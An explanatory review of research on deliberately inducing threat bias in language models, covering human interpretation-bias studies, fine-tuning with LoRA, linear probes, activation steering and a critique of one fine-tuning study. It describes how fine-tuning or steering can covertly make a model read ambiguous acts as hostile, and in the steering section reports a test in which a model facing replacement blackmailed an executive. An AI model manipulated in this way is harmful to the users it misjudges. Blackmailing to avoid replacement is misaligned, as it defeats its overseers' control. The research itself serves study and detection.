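# Deliberately Induced Threat Bias in Language Models: Risks, Detection and Reversal

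## What is a threat bias in a language model?

A threat bias in a language model is an increased tendency to interpret events as threatening or hostile when the evidence does not justify it. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a neighbour stopped on the pavement and looked at their house. The neighbour may have been admiring the new paint, waiting for the dog, or keeping watch on whoever lives there. The event alone does not show which, so a sensible answer would offer the harmless explanations first and perhaps ask whether anything else had happened. A model with a threat bias answers that the neighbour is keeping watch, and it interprets a late reply from a colleague or a laugh in the next room in a similar way.

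A developer, or anyone else who can train a model further, can create such a bias on purpose. The example of the neighbour comes from training data that Milano and Marocco (2026) built for this purpose in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*. Threat bias is a much older concept than language models, and psychologists have measured it in people for decades.

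### Hostile readings in people

Psychologists use the term interpretation bias for a consistent tendency to interpret ambiguous information in one direction, usually negatively. Another of Milano and Marocco's events shows how broad the term is. A friend cancels plans at the last minute. One person thinks the friend must be busy. Another draws the negative conclusion that nobody enjoys their company, but doesn't blame the friend. A third decides that the friend did it to humiliate them.

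Only the last of these is an example of hostile attribution bias, the habit of reading other people's ambiguous acts as intended to harm. Birch, Stewardson and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting cognitive biases to improve social cognition and social emotional health*, give the standard example of a person who mistakes an accidental bump in a crowded hallway for an attack and responds with aggression. Eid, Kenny and colleagues (2025), in *A Digital Mental Health Intervention for Paranoia (the STOP App)*, define paranoia, a closely related concept, as unfounded belief that others intend harm, ranging from mild suspiciousness to delusions of persecution. The word "unfounded" is important when applying this concept to machines.

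Children who see hostile intent in others tend to be more aggressive, though the link is modest. Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues (2019), in *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited*, pooled 111 studies of 29,272 children and adolescents and found an effect of d = 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.39), where d is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. At 0.33, if one picked an aggressive child and a non-aggressive child at random, the aggressive child would have the more hostile score about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The link varied widely between studies. It was far stronger (d = 1.33) when a real child provoked the participant face to face, but that figure comes from two small studies with 57 children in total.

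Verhoef and colleagues found that the link was no stronger when the provocation came from a child the participant already disliked, contrary to what they had expected. They concluded that hostile attribution is a general disposition that operates across many kinds of situation. They included only studies that measured hostile attribution and aggression at the same time, so their data cannot show which comes first.

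Threat bias in people is usually measured with a set of short scenes. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most widely used sets. It has 15 scenes, all with an unpleasant outcome. In five the other person clearly acts on purpose, in five it is clearly an accident, and in five the intention is unclear. In one scene, you walk past a group of teenagers and hear them laugh. Participants rate how deliberate the act was, how angry they feel and how much they blame the person. They also write down why the person did it and what they would do in response, and trained raters score those answers for hostility and aggression. Someone who sees intent in the five deliberate scenes has read them correctly, so the evidence of bias has to come from the other ten.

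These scales have no natural neutral point, so a bias can only be a departure from some comparison group. *Rumination Mediates the Relation of Hostile Attribution to Psychological Maladjustment Among Adolescents* (Iselin, DeCoster and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which more than 500 children in Colombia, Italy and the United States were given ten ambiguous scenes and asked whether the other child in each had acted by accident or on purpose. At about age eleven, the average child answered "on purpose" for 43% of the scenes. These were ordinary children from the community, so a fair number of hostile readings is normal.

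### Training people towards hostile or benign readings

If the habit of interpretation contributes to the behaviour, changing the habit should change the behaviour too. *Induced emotional interpretation bias and anxiety* (Mathews and Mackintosh, 2000) reported five experiments in which repeated exposure to examples led people to interpret ambiguous information as more threatening or more benign. These experiments are the human precedent for a deliberately induced threat bias, and later researchers adapted the method to hostility.

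In *CBM-I Training and Its Effect on Interpretations of Intent* (2021), AlMoghrabi, Franken and colleagues randomly assigned 120 students to hostile, benign or neutral training, 40 to each. The students saw 40 pictures in which one person harms another for no evident reason, such as a girl whose ball hits another girl hard on the head. Below each picture was a sentence with one letter missing. The completed sentence described the harm as an accident for the benign group and as an attack for the hostile group. The students then answered a yes-or-no question about the person's intention and saw whether their answer was marked correct. The neutral group did the same exercise with sentences unrelated to intent. Before and after the training, all the students rated new pictures on a scale from "very likely accidental" to "very likely intentional".

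After training, the benign group gave less hostile judgements than the neutral group (p = .044). The hostile group's scores had moved in the hostile direction but did not differ significantly from the neutral group's (p = .999). The effects were small, and the benign group's own change from before to after training was not significant. The training did not carry over to judgements of facial expressions, where the students looked in a picture, mood or aggression.

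Students in the hostile group answered 27% of the training questions wrongly, compared with 14% in the benign group and 9% in the neutral one. AlMoghrabi and colleagues think some of them kept choosing the kind explanation despite being told it was incorrect, which may be why the training failed. This fits the results of an earlier experiment, *The effects of a novel hostile interpretation bias modification paradigm* (AlMoghrabi, Huijding and Franken, 2018). Hostile training had no overall effect there either, but the students who did better in the training shifted further toward hostile interpretations and behaved more aggressively in a later task.

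Across many such experiments, the training changes people's interpretations more reliably than their behaviour. *The effects of cognitive bias modification on hostile interpretation bias* (2024), a meta-analysis of 16 randomised studies with 1,449 participants, found that training towards benign interpretations reduced hostile ones by a medium amount (d = −0.62). This change appeared only on tests that resembled the training, and aggression fell only in self-reports, which may mean that participants were telling the experimenters what they hoped to hear. A second meta-analysis, *A systematic review with meta-analysis of cognitive bias modification interventions*, covered 29 trials with 2,334 people and found that training reduced aggression more than control conditions did, but it pooled attention training with interpretation training.

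Negative training may also have effects beyond the training task. The review *Cognitive and Neural Aspects of Information Processing in Major Depressive Disorder* cites an experiment in which negative training was associated with stronger emotional reactions to a stressful video afterwards. Overall, a short course of training can make people's interpretations more negative or more benign, though healthy students shift more easily towards benign ones, and the effect is often limited to tasks close to the training. These findings don't establish what happens in a language model, because models are trained differently.

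### How a tilt gets into a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text *x*, it computes a score *z* (a logit) for every token that could come next. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j)}$$

The numerator makes the score of token *i* positive, and dividing by the denominator, the total for all candidates, makes the probabilities add up to one. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

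If only two tokens could follow the text "My friend cancelled because she was", "busy" with a score of 2 and "angry" with a score of 1, softmax would give "busy" 73% and "angry" 27%. Raising the score of "angry" by 2 would swap the percentages. Only the differences between scores matter, and adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 7.4, whatever its starting probability. The change in probability, however, depends heavily on the starting point. A hostile reading with a probability of one in a thousand rises to about seven in a thousand, which hardly anyone would notice, while one that began at 50% rises to 88%. Raising the scores of all hostile readings by the same amount therefore shows most in ambiguous cases, which is a good reason to test models with the psychologists' ambiguous scenes.

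Researchers often apply the formula to a short list of permitted answers instead of the whole vocabulary, as Milano and Marocco did when they gave questionnaires to their models. The resulting probabilities are relative to that list. If a model gives the hostile option a probability of 0.9% and the benign option 0.1%, the formula gives 90% for the hostile option, even though the model would almost always have written something else.

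The scores come from the model's weights, billions of numbers set by training. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For each example, the procedure computes a penalty, −log *P*(target answer), which is large when the model gives the target answer a low probability. It then adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the penalty. The Rotterdam students could keep giving the charitable answer and accept the red "incorrect" on the screen, whereas in fine-tuning the wrong answer itself causes the weights to change.

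Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix *W* holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, which Milano and Marocco used, *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. These added weights are called an adapter. Anyone who has the adapter as a separate file can remove it and recover the original model, unless someone has already merged *BA* into *W*.

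The terms "disposition" and "persona" come from descriptions of people, so they need careful definition when applied to models. A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across many contexts. A persona is a coherent character, with its own traits and manner, that a model's answers express. A model can have one without the other. An instruction to play a paranoid detective produces a vivid persona, which normally disappears when the instruction is removed. A model that sorts customer complaints might have a marked threat bias, labelling clumsy messages as abuse week after week, without expressing any character.

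Neither word implies that the model feels afraid or believes in enemies. A model's "hostile disposition" refers to the probabilities of its outputs over a wide range of inputs. Clinical scales call for the same caution. Milano and Marocco gave their models questionnaires for depression and paranoia, but warned that nobody has validated them for artificial agents. A high score shows which answers the model favours and is not a diagnosis.

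As with the children, "raised" means higher than some baseline, and the natural baseline is the same model before the extra training. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading Too Much Into It?* that ordinary models already offer more negative than positive explanations of ambiguous social events, so zero hostility would be the wrong baseline.

### What it is easily confused with

Some researchers use "negative bias" for a model's habit of answering "no" to yes-or-no questions. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 the same questions in two forms, one asking for "yes" or "no" and the other offering equivalent statements as lettered options. The models leaned further towards the negative answer when it was the word "no" than when it was a lettered option. The habit was strongest when a model lacked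 the knowledge to answer, and in those cases it appeared in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Song and colleagues conclude that the habit depends much more on the answer's form than on its meaning.

A model's tendency to answer "no" can badly distort the results of a test for threat bias. The same "no" counts as a harmless reading if the question is "Did the neighbour mean any harm?" and as a threatening one if it is "Is the neighbour harmless?" A tester can expose the problem by asking both questions, or by offering the two readings as lettered options.

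Threat bias also differs from prejudice against a social group, although prejudice too can make a model see menace in an innocent act. Stereotype benchmarks such as StereoSet and BBQ, both of which *Talent or Luck?* (2025) cites in its study of attribution bias in language models, test whether a model's answers depend on the group a person belongs to. The simplest check is to change only the neighbour's name or nationality in the story. If the hostile reading depends on that detail, the model is prejudiced, whereas a general threat bias would raise suspicion of the neighbour regardless. The two can occur together, and someone could train a model to read hostility only into the acts of one group, in which case both descriptions would apply.

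Justified suspicion is the hardest to distinguish from a threat bias, because both can produce the same words. If the neighbour also photographed the locks, and two houses in the street have had break-ins this month, "They may be watching the house" is a reasonable concern, and a model that dismisses it is making a mistake. People sometimes need to worry more. *When We Should Worry More*, a study of health behaviour, trained participants towards positive or negative interpretations and measured how much they worried about melanoma, a skin cancer.

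Judging how likely an event is to be a threat is separate from deciding how to respond. A bank's fraud system may reasonably hold a payment that has a 5% chance of being fraudulent, because a short delay does much less harm than a theft. The system becomes biased when it estimates that 5% chance as 60%. This bias shows in how often a model raises the alarm over harmless events. The total number of alarms does not reveal it, since a model that calls everything hostile also catches every real threat.

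## How do unmodified models read ambiguous behaviour?

Unmodified language models attribute less malice than people do, at least in whistleblowing, the one situation that researchers have examined closely. An observer can plausibly attribute whistleblowing to either duty or spite. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave five models a story that two groups of people (125 and 742 participants) had already judged. The models largely agreed with people about which choices reflected well on the whistleblower's character, but they rated his hostile motives 1.07 points lower on average on a six-point scale.

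This finding and the negative lean that Fong and colleagues found in ordinary models can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Fong and colleagues compared a model's negative explanations with its positive ones, whereas Wu and Dreher compared models with people, who may be even more negative.

### The whistleblower study

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) used the same story to find out where the difference comes from. The reader imagines being a physician at a clinic where a colleague, Dr Schmitt, bills the health insurer for treatments that never took place. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, learns of this and either keeps quiet or tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. The reader then rates 12 statements about Dr Bauer's reasons from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements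 are about duty, three about concern for others, three about self-interest and three about intent to harm, such as wanting to humiliate someone. Only intent to harm corresponds to hostile attribution as psychologists define it.

The main model was Gemma 4 12B, an open model. For each version of the story, it answered as 200 simulated respondents whose ages, genders and student status were matched to the human samples. It rated Dr Bauer's intent to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did, depending on his action. When he reported the fraud, it also rated his self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower and his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher. Four of Anthropic's Claude models showed the same pattern, though their ratings of intent to harm were 0.08 to 1.71 points below people's.

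Gemma's ratings were not charitable in every case. When Dr Bauer kept quiet, it rated him below the human average on all four motives, including duty and concern for others. Like the human participants, it gave its highest ratings of intent to harm when he went to the newspaper.

### Reading the model's internals with linear probes

A model might give a low malice rating because it internally represents the behaviour as hardly malicious. It might also represent the behaviour as malicious but leave this out of its answer, perhaps because its developers trained it to avoid accusing people. If the omitted reading were already strongly hostile, inducing threat bias would only require training the model to stop withholding it.

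Wu and Shi tested this with linear probes. As a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of them:

$$s = \sum_i w_i z_i + b$$

Here $z_i$ are the activations, rescaled to comparable sizes. Researchers fit the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ on texts whose content they know, so that *s* is positive when a text has the property of interest and negative otherwise. Fitting them does not change the language model.

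The probes learned from 70 everyday events, such as reporting something to a landlord or a coach. Each event appeared in four versions that differed only in the sentence giving the person's motive, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the type of event. To compare a probe's score with the model's own rating, Wu and Shi put both on a common scale:

$$I = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{opposite}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{motive}} - \bar{s}_{\text{opposite}}}$$

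Texts that state the motive score 1 on average, and texts that state its opposite score 0. If those averages were 6 and −4 before rescaling, a score of −3 would become 0.1. Wu and Shi rescaled the ratings in the same way and took both measurements at the same point, just before the model gave its rating.

For intent to harm, the probe gave 0.10 when Dr Bauer told the compliance office and 0.16 when he told the authorities, while Gemma's ratings were −0.02 and 0.01. These gaps were within the margin of error, so there was no clear sign that the ratings understated malice. But they did overstate duty and concern for others when Dr Bauer told the compliance office. The probe gave 0.69 for duty, against a rating of 1.18, and 0.05 for concern for others, against a rating of 0.79.

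When Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the probe's reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, so a low reading does not simply mean that the probe is insensitive. A sentence that only gave Dr Bauer a reason for resentment raised the probe's reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

The probe still measures only one direction in the activations, and the model could encode malice in another form. Wu and Shi could read the internals of only one model. They also tried Gemma as it was before instruction training, but its ratings varied too little for a useful comparison, so the origin of the charitable tendency remains unknown.

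### What the model volunteers

Because rating scales introduce the idea of malice, Wu and Shi also tested which motives Gemma would give unprompted. They used a similar story in which Stephan, an insurance employee, learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. In the original human study, 201 people wrote why they thought he acted as he did. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story. A second language model, which was not told who had written each answer, sorted them all by motive.

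Wu and Shi also ran the story with one extra sentence, which either gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues or said that he had moved an armchair in his flat. The table gives the share of answers that named a hostile motive.

| What Stephan did | People | Gemma | Gemma, armchair added | Gemma, grudge added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept quiet | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| Reported it internally | 11.8% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
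| Told the regulator | 9.3% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Told a newspaper | 16.3% | 1% | 7% | 93% |

Gemma can evidently read ambiguous behaviour as hostile, and a single sentence about a grudge is enough to make it do so. A grudge is evidence of hostility, so responding to it is not in itself a threat bias. An induced bias would appear as high figures in the columns without the grudge.

It is harder to say whether 55% to 93% is too high, because no human participants read the grudge version. The 69% figure for keeping quiet looks suspicious, since silence protected the colleagues Stephan resented.

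### Moving the readings by steering

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting one, to change what the model does. For each motive, Wu and Shi averaged the activations over the texts that stated it and subtracted the average for texts stating its opposite. They then added a multiple of that difference at one layer, at the point where Gemma was about to give its rating:

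$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{motive}} - \mu_{\text{opposite}})$$

Without steering, Gemma's ratings averaged 0.70 points below people's for intent to harm and 0.89 below for self-interest. Steering towards intent to harm with α = 0.88 closed the first gap and reduced the second to 0.06 points. The ratings changed smoothly, and the model kept giving valid answers. In an earlier trial, random directions of the same length had almost stopped it from producing numbers, so the effect depends on the particular direction.

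Someone who can run an open model and alter its activations can make it read behaviour as more hostile without any training, while its answers still look normal. But the alteration had to be large. At α = 0.88, Wu and Shi added most of the difference in activations between texts that state malice outright and texts that state the opposite, and this raised Gemma's suspicion only to an ordinary human level. The change also increased Gemma's overrating of concern for others from 0.53 to 0.78 points.

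*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an accurate probe shows only that information is present in a model, not that steering along the probe's direction will change the output. When Wu and Shi steered along a probe's direction, moderate pushes barely affected the ratings, and very large ones left the model unable to answer.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, derived directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from short stories about characters who felt each emotion. The "afraid" direction raised the scores of tokens such as "panic", "terror" and "paran". In one test, an early version of the model played an AI system that learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive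 in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero.

Smaller models also respond to steering. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering towards "hostile" strengthened the corresponding internal signal in all nine models tested. Neither study measured how a model interprets another person's ambiguous act, so it is still unknown whether emotion directions can produce a threat bias.

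### How far a prompt can darken the readings

Most users have no access to a model's activations but can still influence it through prompts. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) placed anxious or neutral passages before an anxiety questionnaire. Six of the twelve models answered consistently enough to use, and all six scored higher after anxious passages than after neutral ones.

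The same researchers then gave the models short stories, each with a question that the story had too little information to answer. In one, a grandfather and grandson try to book a cab, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. Naming either one counted as biased. The models gave more biased answers after an anxious passage than with no passage, but neutral passages had about as large an effect, so much of the increase may come from having any extra text before the question. Passages that produced higher anxiety scores were also associated with slightly more biased answers.

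*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte et al., 2025) tested whether calming text could lower GPT-4's anxiety score after traumatic text had raised it. On a scale from 20 to 80, GPT-4 scored 30.8 with no added text and 67.8 after first-person accounts of traumatic events such as an accident or an ambush. When a relaxation exercise followed the account, the score fell to 44.4, still well above the starting score. The scores are based on GPT-4's responses to statements such as "I am tense". A high score may mean only that the model kept answering in the narrator's voice, and it does not show that GPT-4 would judge a neighbour's ambiguous behaviour more harshly.

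Later work gives little reason to expect a large effect from emotional wording alone. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put short emotional sentences before standard test questions and usually found only small changes in accuracy. Accuracy varied most on questions about people's intentions and feelings, but it did not consistently rise or fall. However, in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026), five of six commercial models endorsed rash decisions more readily when the user expressed emotion. A model might likewise agree with a frightened user who already suspects the neighbour, though the experiment did not test this.

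Content appears to matter more than tone. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) asked a model with only one billion weights to continue a story about walking down a quiet residential street after sunset. Another model rated the threat in the continuations at 3.45 out of 10. The rating rose to 6.60 when the prompt said that bad things had happened "in places like this", including a robbery and a dog bite. Adding an emotion direction instead of this text gave 4.88. However, the added text gives some reason to be cautious on such a street, and a menacing story is not a judgement about a real person.

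Assigning a model a role might have a similar effect. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026) left security-expert roles out of its prompts because such roles could lead a model to see malicious intent where there is none, but did not measure whether they do.

### Why a prompt wears off and training does not

A model computes its scores for the next token from its input *x* and its weights *W*, or $z = f(x; W)$. Putting a frightening passage *p* before the input changes the calculation to $f(p + x; W)$. In a new conversation without the passage, the calculation returns to $f(x; W)$. Fine-tuning changes *W*, so its effect carries over to every later input.

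The emotion research fits this account. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion signals in Claude followed whatever was relevant to the current passage, and found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the activations. The model can still draw on earlier text while that text remains in the conversation.

A prompt's effect can last longer if a company places the same instructions before every conversation or a chatbot's memory feature reinserts old notes. But the cause is still text that someone with access can read and delete.

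### Which baseline?

If someone trained Gemma until its average rating of intent to harm rose by 0.70 points, its ratings would be markedly more hostile than the original model's but close to people's. The facts cannot settle whether the new ratings are too hostile, because Dr Bauer is fictional and the story never gives his real motive.

The unmodified model is the best baseline for showing that training changed something, provided that testers give both versions the same questions. This comparison doesn't show whether the change made the model worse, because the original may already have been wrong. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit, 2026) found that three open models gave too little weight to people's goals when classifying posts written during disasters. One model classified a post sharing a link to shelter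 for horses during a fire as a request for help, when the writer was offering it.

Human judgements show which readings people find plausible, but people have hostile biases of their own, and their answers vary with the sample and the wording. A more charitable reading is also not necessarily more accurate. Wu and Shi point out that a model is not an unbiased observer if it misses malice where people infer it.

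Because the definition of threat bias depends on the evidence, evaluators should judge a model's readings against the facts wherever someone can establish them, for instance with messages that investigators later confirmed as fraudulent or harmless. Ambiguous scenes can show that a model has become more suspicious, but finding out whether it is now wrong more often requires cases with known answers.

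## Can fine-tuning install a lasting threat bias?

Fine-tuning can give a language model a threat bias that appears without any instruction to be suspicious. The main evidence is a May 2026 study by Milano and Marocco, one of the few to induce threat bias itself. They trained two models to pick suspicious explanations of everyday events, and the bias then appeared in both questionnaires and sentence-completion tests. How long the bias would last is much less certain, and they left that question open.

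### Training on single choices

Milano and Marocco started from the criteria for major depressive disorder and paranoid personality disorder in DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association. They used a language model to generate everyday situations with numbered options, 1,000 choices for each condition. This training data contained no paranoid speeches for the models to imitate. For depression, the options were mainly actions, such as staying in bed or going to a party. For paranoia, they were explanations of ambiguous events, such as a neighbour stopping to look at the house.

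The target answer in each example was just the number of one option, such as "2". Training therefore raised the probability of that number and never rewarded the model for writing a suspicious sentence, although suspicious sentences did appear among the options. If the model later finishes an ordinary sentence in a suspicious way, it is doing something that its target answers never contained.

Milano and Marocco trained a depressed, a paranoid and a healthy version of each of two 2024 models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and a member of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family. The healthy version learned to choose the adaptive or trusting option.

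Two other versions of Qwen served as controls. One learned to choose options at random, and the other learned always to choose a negative option that was not based on the diagnostic criteria. These controls were needed to test whether any unusual training could disturb a model enough to raise its scores, and whether the paranoia data had only made the model more negative in general.

### Measuring the shift

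The simplest of the study's three measures is probability mass, the share of the probability that goes to threatening options. If *O* is the set of options that a question allows, and *T* is the set of threatening ones among them, then

$$\text{mass on threat} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} P(i \mid x)}{\sum_{j \in O} P(j \mid x)}$$

The calculation includes only answers on the list, so a high figure doesn't mean the model would often give a threatening answer unprompted.

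The other two measures compare everything a pair of models might say next, with no list of options. Take an invented case in which a healthy model and a biased one complete the words "People are":

| Next word | Healthy model, *P* | Biased model, *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| kind | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| busy | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| watching | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for each word, and averages these logarithms using the first model's probabilities as weights:

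$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P(i) \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Here "kind" contributes 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or 0.88. "Busy" contributes nothing, and "watching" contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6), or −0.18. The total is about 0.70 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. This total measures the average extra surprise for someone who expects words from the biased model but gets them from the healthy one. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

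KL divergence depends on which model comes first. With the biased model first, the total is 0.82, and "watching" now contributes 1.08 while "kind" contributes −0.25. Milano and Marocco report that negative words such as "tired", "alone" and "threat" account for most of the KL divergence they found. This fits a calculation with the biased model first, because a word that has become more likely adds to the total only in that order.

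The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the dependence on order. It compares each model with *M*, the average of the two distributions, and takes the mean of the results:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

In the example, *M* is 0.45, 0.20 and 0.35. The healthy model's divergence from *M* is 0.18 and the biased model's is 0.16. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is their average, about 0.17 nats. Its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69.

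Both divergences measure how much two models differ, regardless of what the words mean. Replacing "watching" with "dancing" in both the biased and healthy models' outputs would leave every number above unchanged. A large divergence is therefore evidence of threat bias only if someone also checks which words became more likely.

### What changed

On average, the paranoid Llama assigned 89% of the probability to threatening readings, compared with 18% for the healthy Llama. The odds of a threatening reading rose by a factor of 37, from about 4.6 to 1 against to about 8 to 1 in favour. Adding about 3.6 to the score of every threatening option would have the same effect.

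Milano and Marocco reported results for all five versions of Qwen. The next table gives the average probability of the pathological answer on two questionnaires written for people, the Green et al. Paranoid Thought Scales and the Beck Depression Inventory. Whether such questionnaires are valid for models is a separate question. The last column gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence on sentence completions. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

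| Version of Qwen | Paranoia | Depression | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 15% (11–19%) | 13% (9–17%) | 0.06 (0.03–0.09) |
| Depressed | 26% (19–33%) | 88% (80–96%) | 0.23 (0.16–0.30) |
| Paranoid | 92% (88–96%) | 23% (14–32%) | 0.27 (0.18–0.36) |
| Random | 36% (25–47%) | 32% (23–41%) | 0.15 (0.12–0.18) |
| Generically negative | 66% (52–80%) | 82% (69–95%) | 0.20 (0.14–0.26) |

The paranoid version scored very high on paranoia and low on depression, so the training did more than make Qwen negative. The generically negative version scored high on both, but its confidence interval for paranoia lies entirely below the paranoid version's. The equivalent comparison for depression is much weaker, because 82% and 88% are too close to tell apart.

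The random version casts some doubt on the last column. It had learned no pattern, yet its divergence was 0.15, well over half of the depressed version's. Some of the divergence in every version may come from the training format rather than the content. The healthy version's divergence of 0.06 is also puzzling, since a model's divergence from itself is zero. That figure must come from a comparison with some other model, perhaps the original Qwen.

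The profiles also overlapped somewhat. In a comparison that included an anxiety scale, the depressed version scored 0.80 on anxiety and more than 0.95 on depression. Milano and Marocco call this anxiety score moderate and conclude that the models generalise "without leaking into unrelated symptom clusters". In their abstract, they claim only partial specificity, which fits the scores better.

The main evidence that the bias reaches beyond multiple-choice questions comes from sentence completions. Milano and Marocco used sentence beginnings from the Rotter Incomplete Sentences Blank, a 1950 psychological test in which people finish phrases in their own words. After "I feel", the healthy version's most likely words were "grateful" (40%), "excited" (9%) and "good" (2%). The depressed version's were "tired" (8%), "sad" (5%) and "nothing" (4%). The paranoid versions also moved towards negative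 words, including "death" and "dying". A learned preference for certain option numbers could raise a model's questionnaire scores, but it would not explain these changes in word choice.

The researchers compared the shift on these psychological prompts with the shift on neutral or factual ones. Each figure below is the divergence between the named version and the healthy version of the same model.

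| Version | KL, psychological | KL, factual | Jensen-Shannon, psychological | Jensen-Shannon, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed Llama | 0.88 (0.72–1.04) | 0.50 (0.25–0.75) | 0.19 (0.15–0.23) | 0.13 (0.07–0.19) |
| Depressed Qwen | 1.10 (0.59–1.61) | 0.35 (0.19–0.51) | 0.23 (0.16–0.30) | 0.10 (0.06–0.14) |
| Paranoid Llama | 0.83 (0.55–1.11) | 0.22 (0.13–0.31) | 0.18 (0.13–0.23) | 0.06 (0.03–0.09) |
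| Paranoid Qwen | 1.44 (0.75–2.13) | 0.36 (0.22–0.50) | 0.27 (0.18–0.36) | 0.11 (0.07–0.15) |

If these figures are in nats, the paranoid Llama's KL divergence of 0.18 is about the size of the shift in the "People are" example. Its divergence was roughly a quarter as large on factual prompts as on psychological ones.

### How well the claims hold up

Some of the intervals in the divergence table are wide because each figure is an average over only ten prompts. Milano and Marocco report p-values below 0.001 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks paired differences by size. With ten pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value this test can produce is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. A one-sided test can produce a value just below 0.001, but only if all ten differences are in the same direction. If the test did use the ten prompts, the reported significance is hard to interpret. The effects were large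 (Cohen's d, the same measure as in the studies of children, ranged from 1.28 to 2.05), but ten sentence beginnings are a small sample of what people write to a chatbot.

The shift on factual prompts isn't a threat bias, because a sentence about the boiling point of water leaves nothing to interpret. For the depressed Llama, the intervals for psychological and factual prompts overlap on both measures, so it is unclear whether the training affected psychological sentences more than others. In the other three rows the intervals don't overlap. The paranoid models therefore seem to have undergone a large change on text about people and feelings, plus a smaller general one.

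The original Llama would also have been a better baseline than the healthy version, which Milano and Marocco had fine-tuned too. The gap between 89% and 18% combines the effects of training one version towards suspicion and the other towards trust. If the original model had put 40% on threatening readings, the suspicious training would account for 49 of the 71 points and the trusting training for the rest. Still, a probability near 90% is too high whatever the original model would have given, because a typical threatening answer in these tests was "They are plotting against me", which nothing in the question supports.

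The test also closely resembled the training, because the model learned to explain ambiguous events by hostile intent and was then tested on a scale about hostile intent. In people, interpretation training changes answers mostly on tests that resemble the training, and the same could be true here. With the depression data, the training and test differed more, since the model was trained on choosing actions and tested on completing sentences about feelings, but the controls were also least convincing there.

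Option probabilities may not match what a model would write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two in six older models. On questions from opinion surveys, the smallest Llama 2 model's most probable option differed from its written answer 66% of the time, compared with 13% for the largest. Refusals caused many of the mismatches. The prompt's format also affected the probabilities. When the prompt contained a sample answer of "C", the largest model's most probable option was "C" about 85% of the time.

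Milano and Marocco's models may be more consistent, because they were trained to answer with an option number. But the questionnaires then test the models in the same format used in training. The sentence completions avoid this problem, but there were only ten prompts.

The training prompt also reportedly told the model to pick the maladaptive option, so the model could have learned to follow that instruction without acquiring a general bias. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that such instructions can greatly affect what a model learns. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and the test questions did not, the model almost never answered in Spanish, though it still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction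 makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model less.

By that reasoning, the instruction in Milano and Marocco's data should have weakened the bias in ordinary use. But the bias still appeared on the sentence beginnings, which carried no instruction. Obedience cannot explain that result, which counts in favour of the study. The same choices might have produced a stronger bias under a neutral prompt, but testing this would require another set of models.

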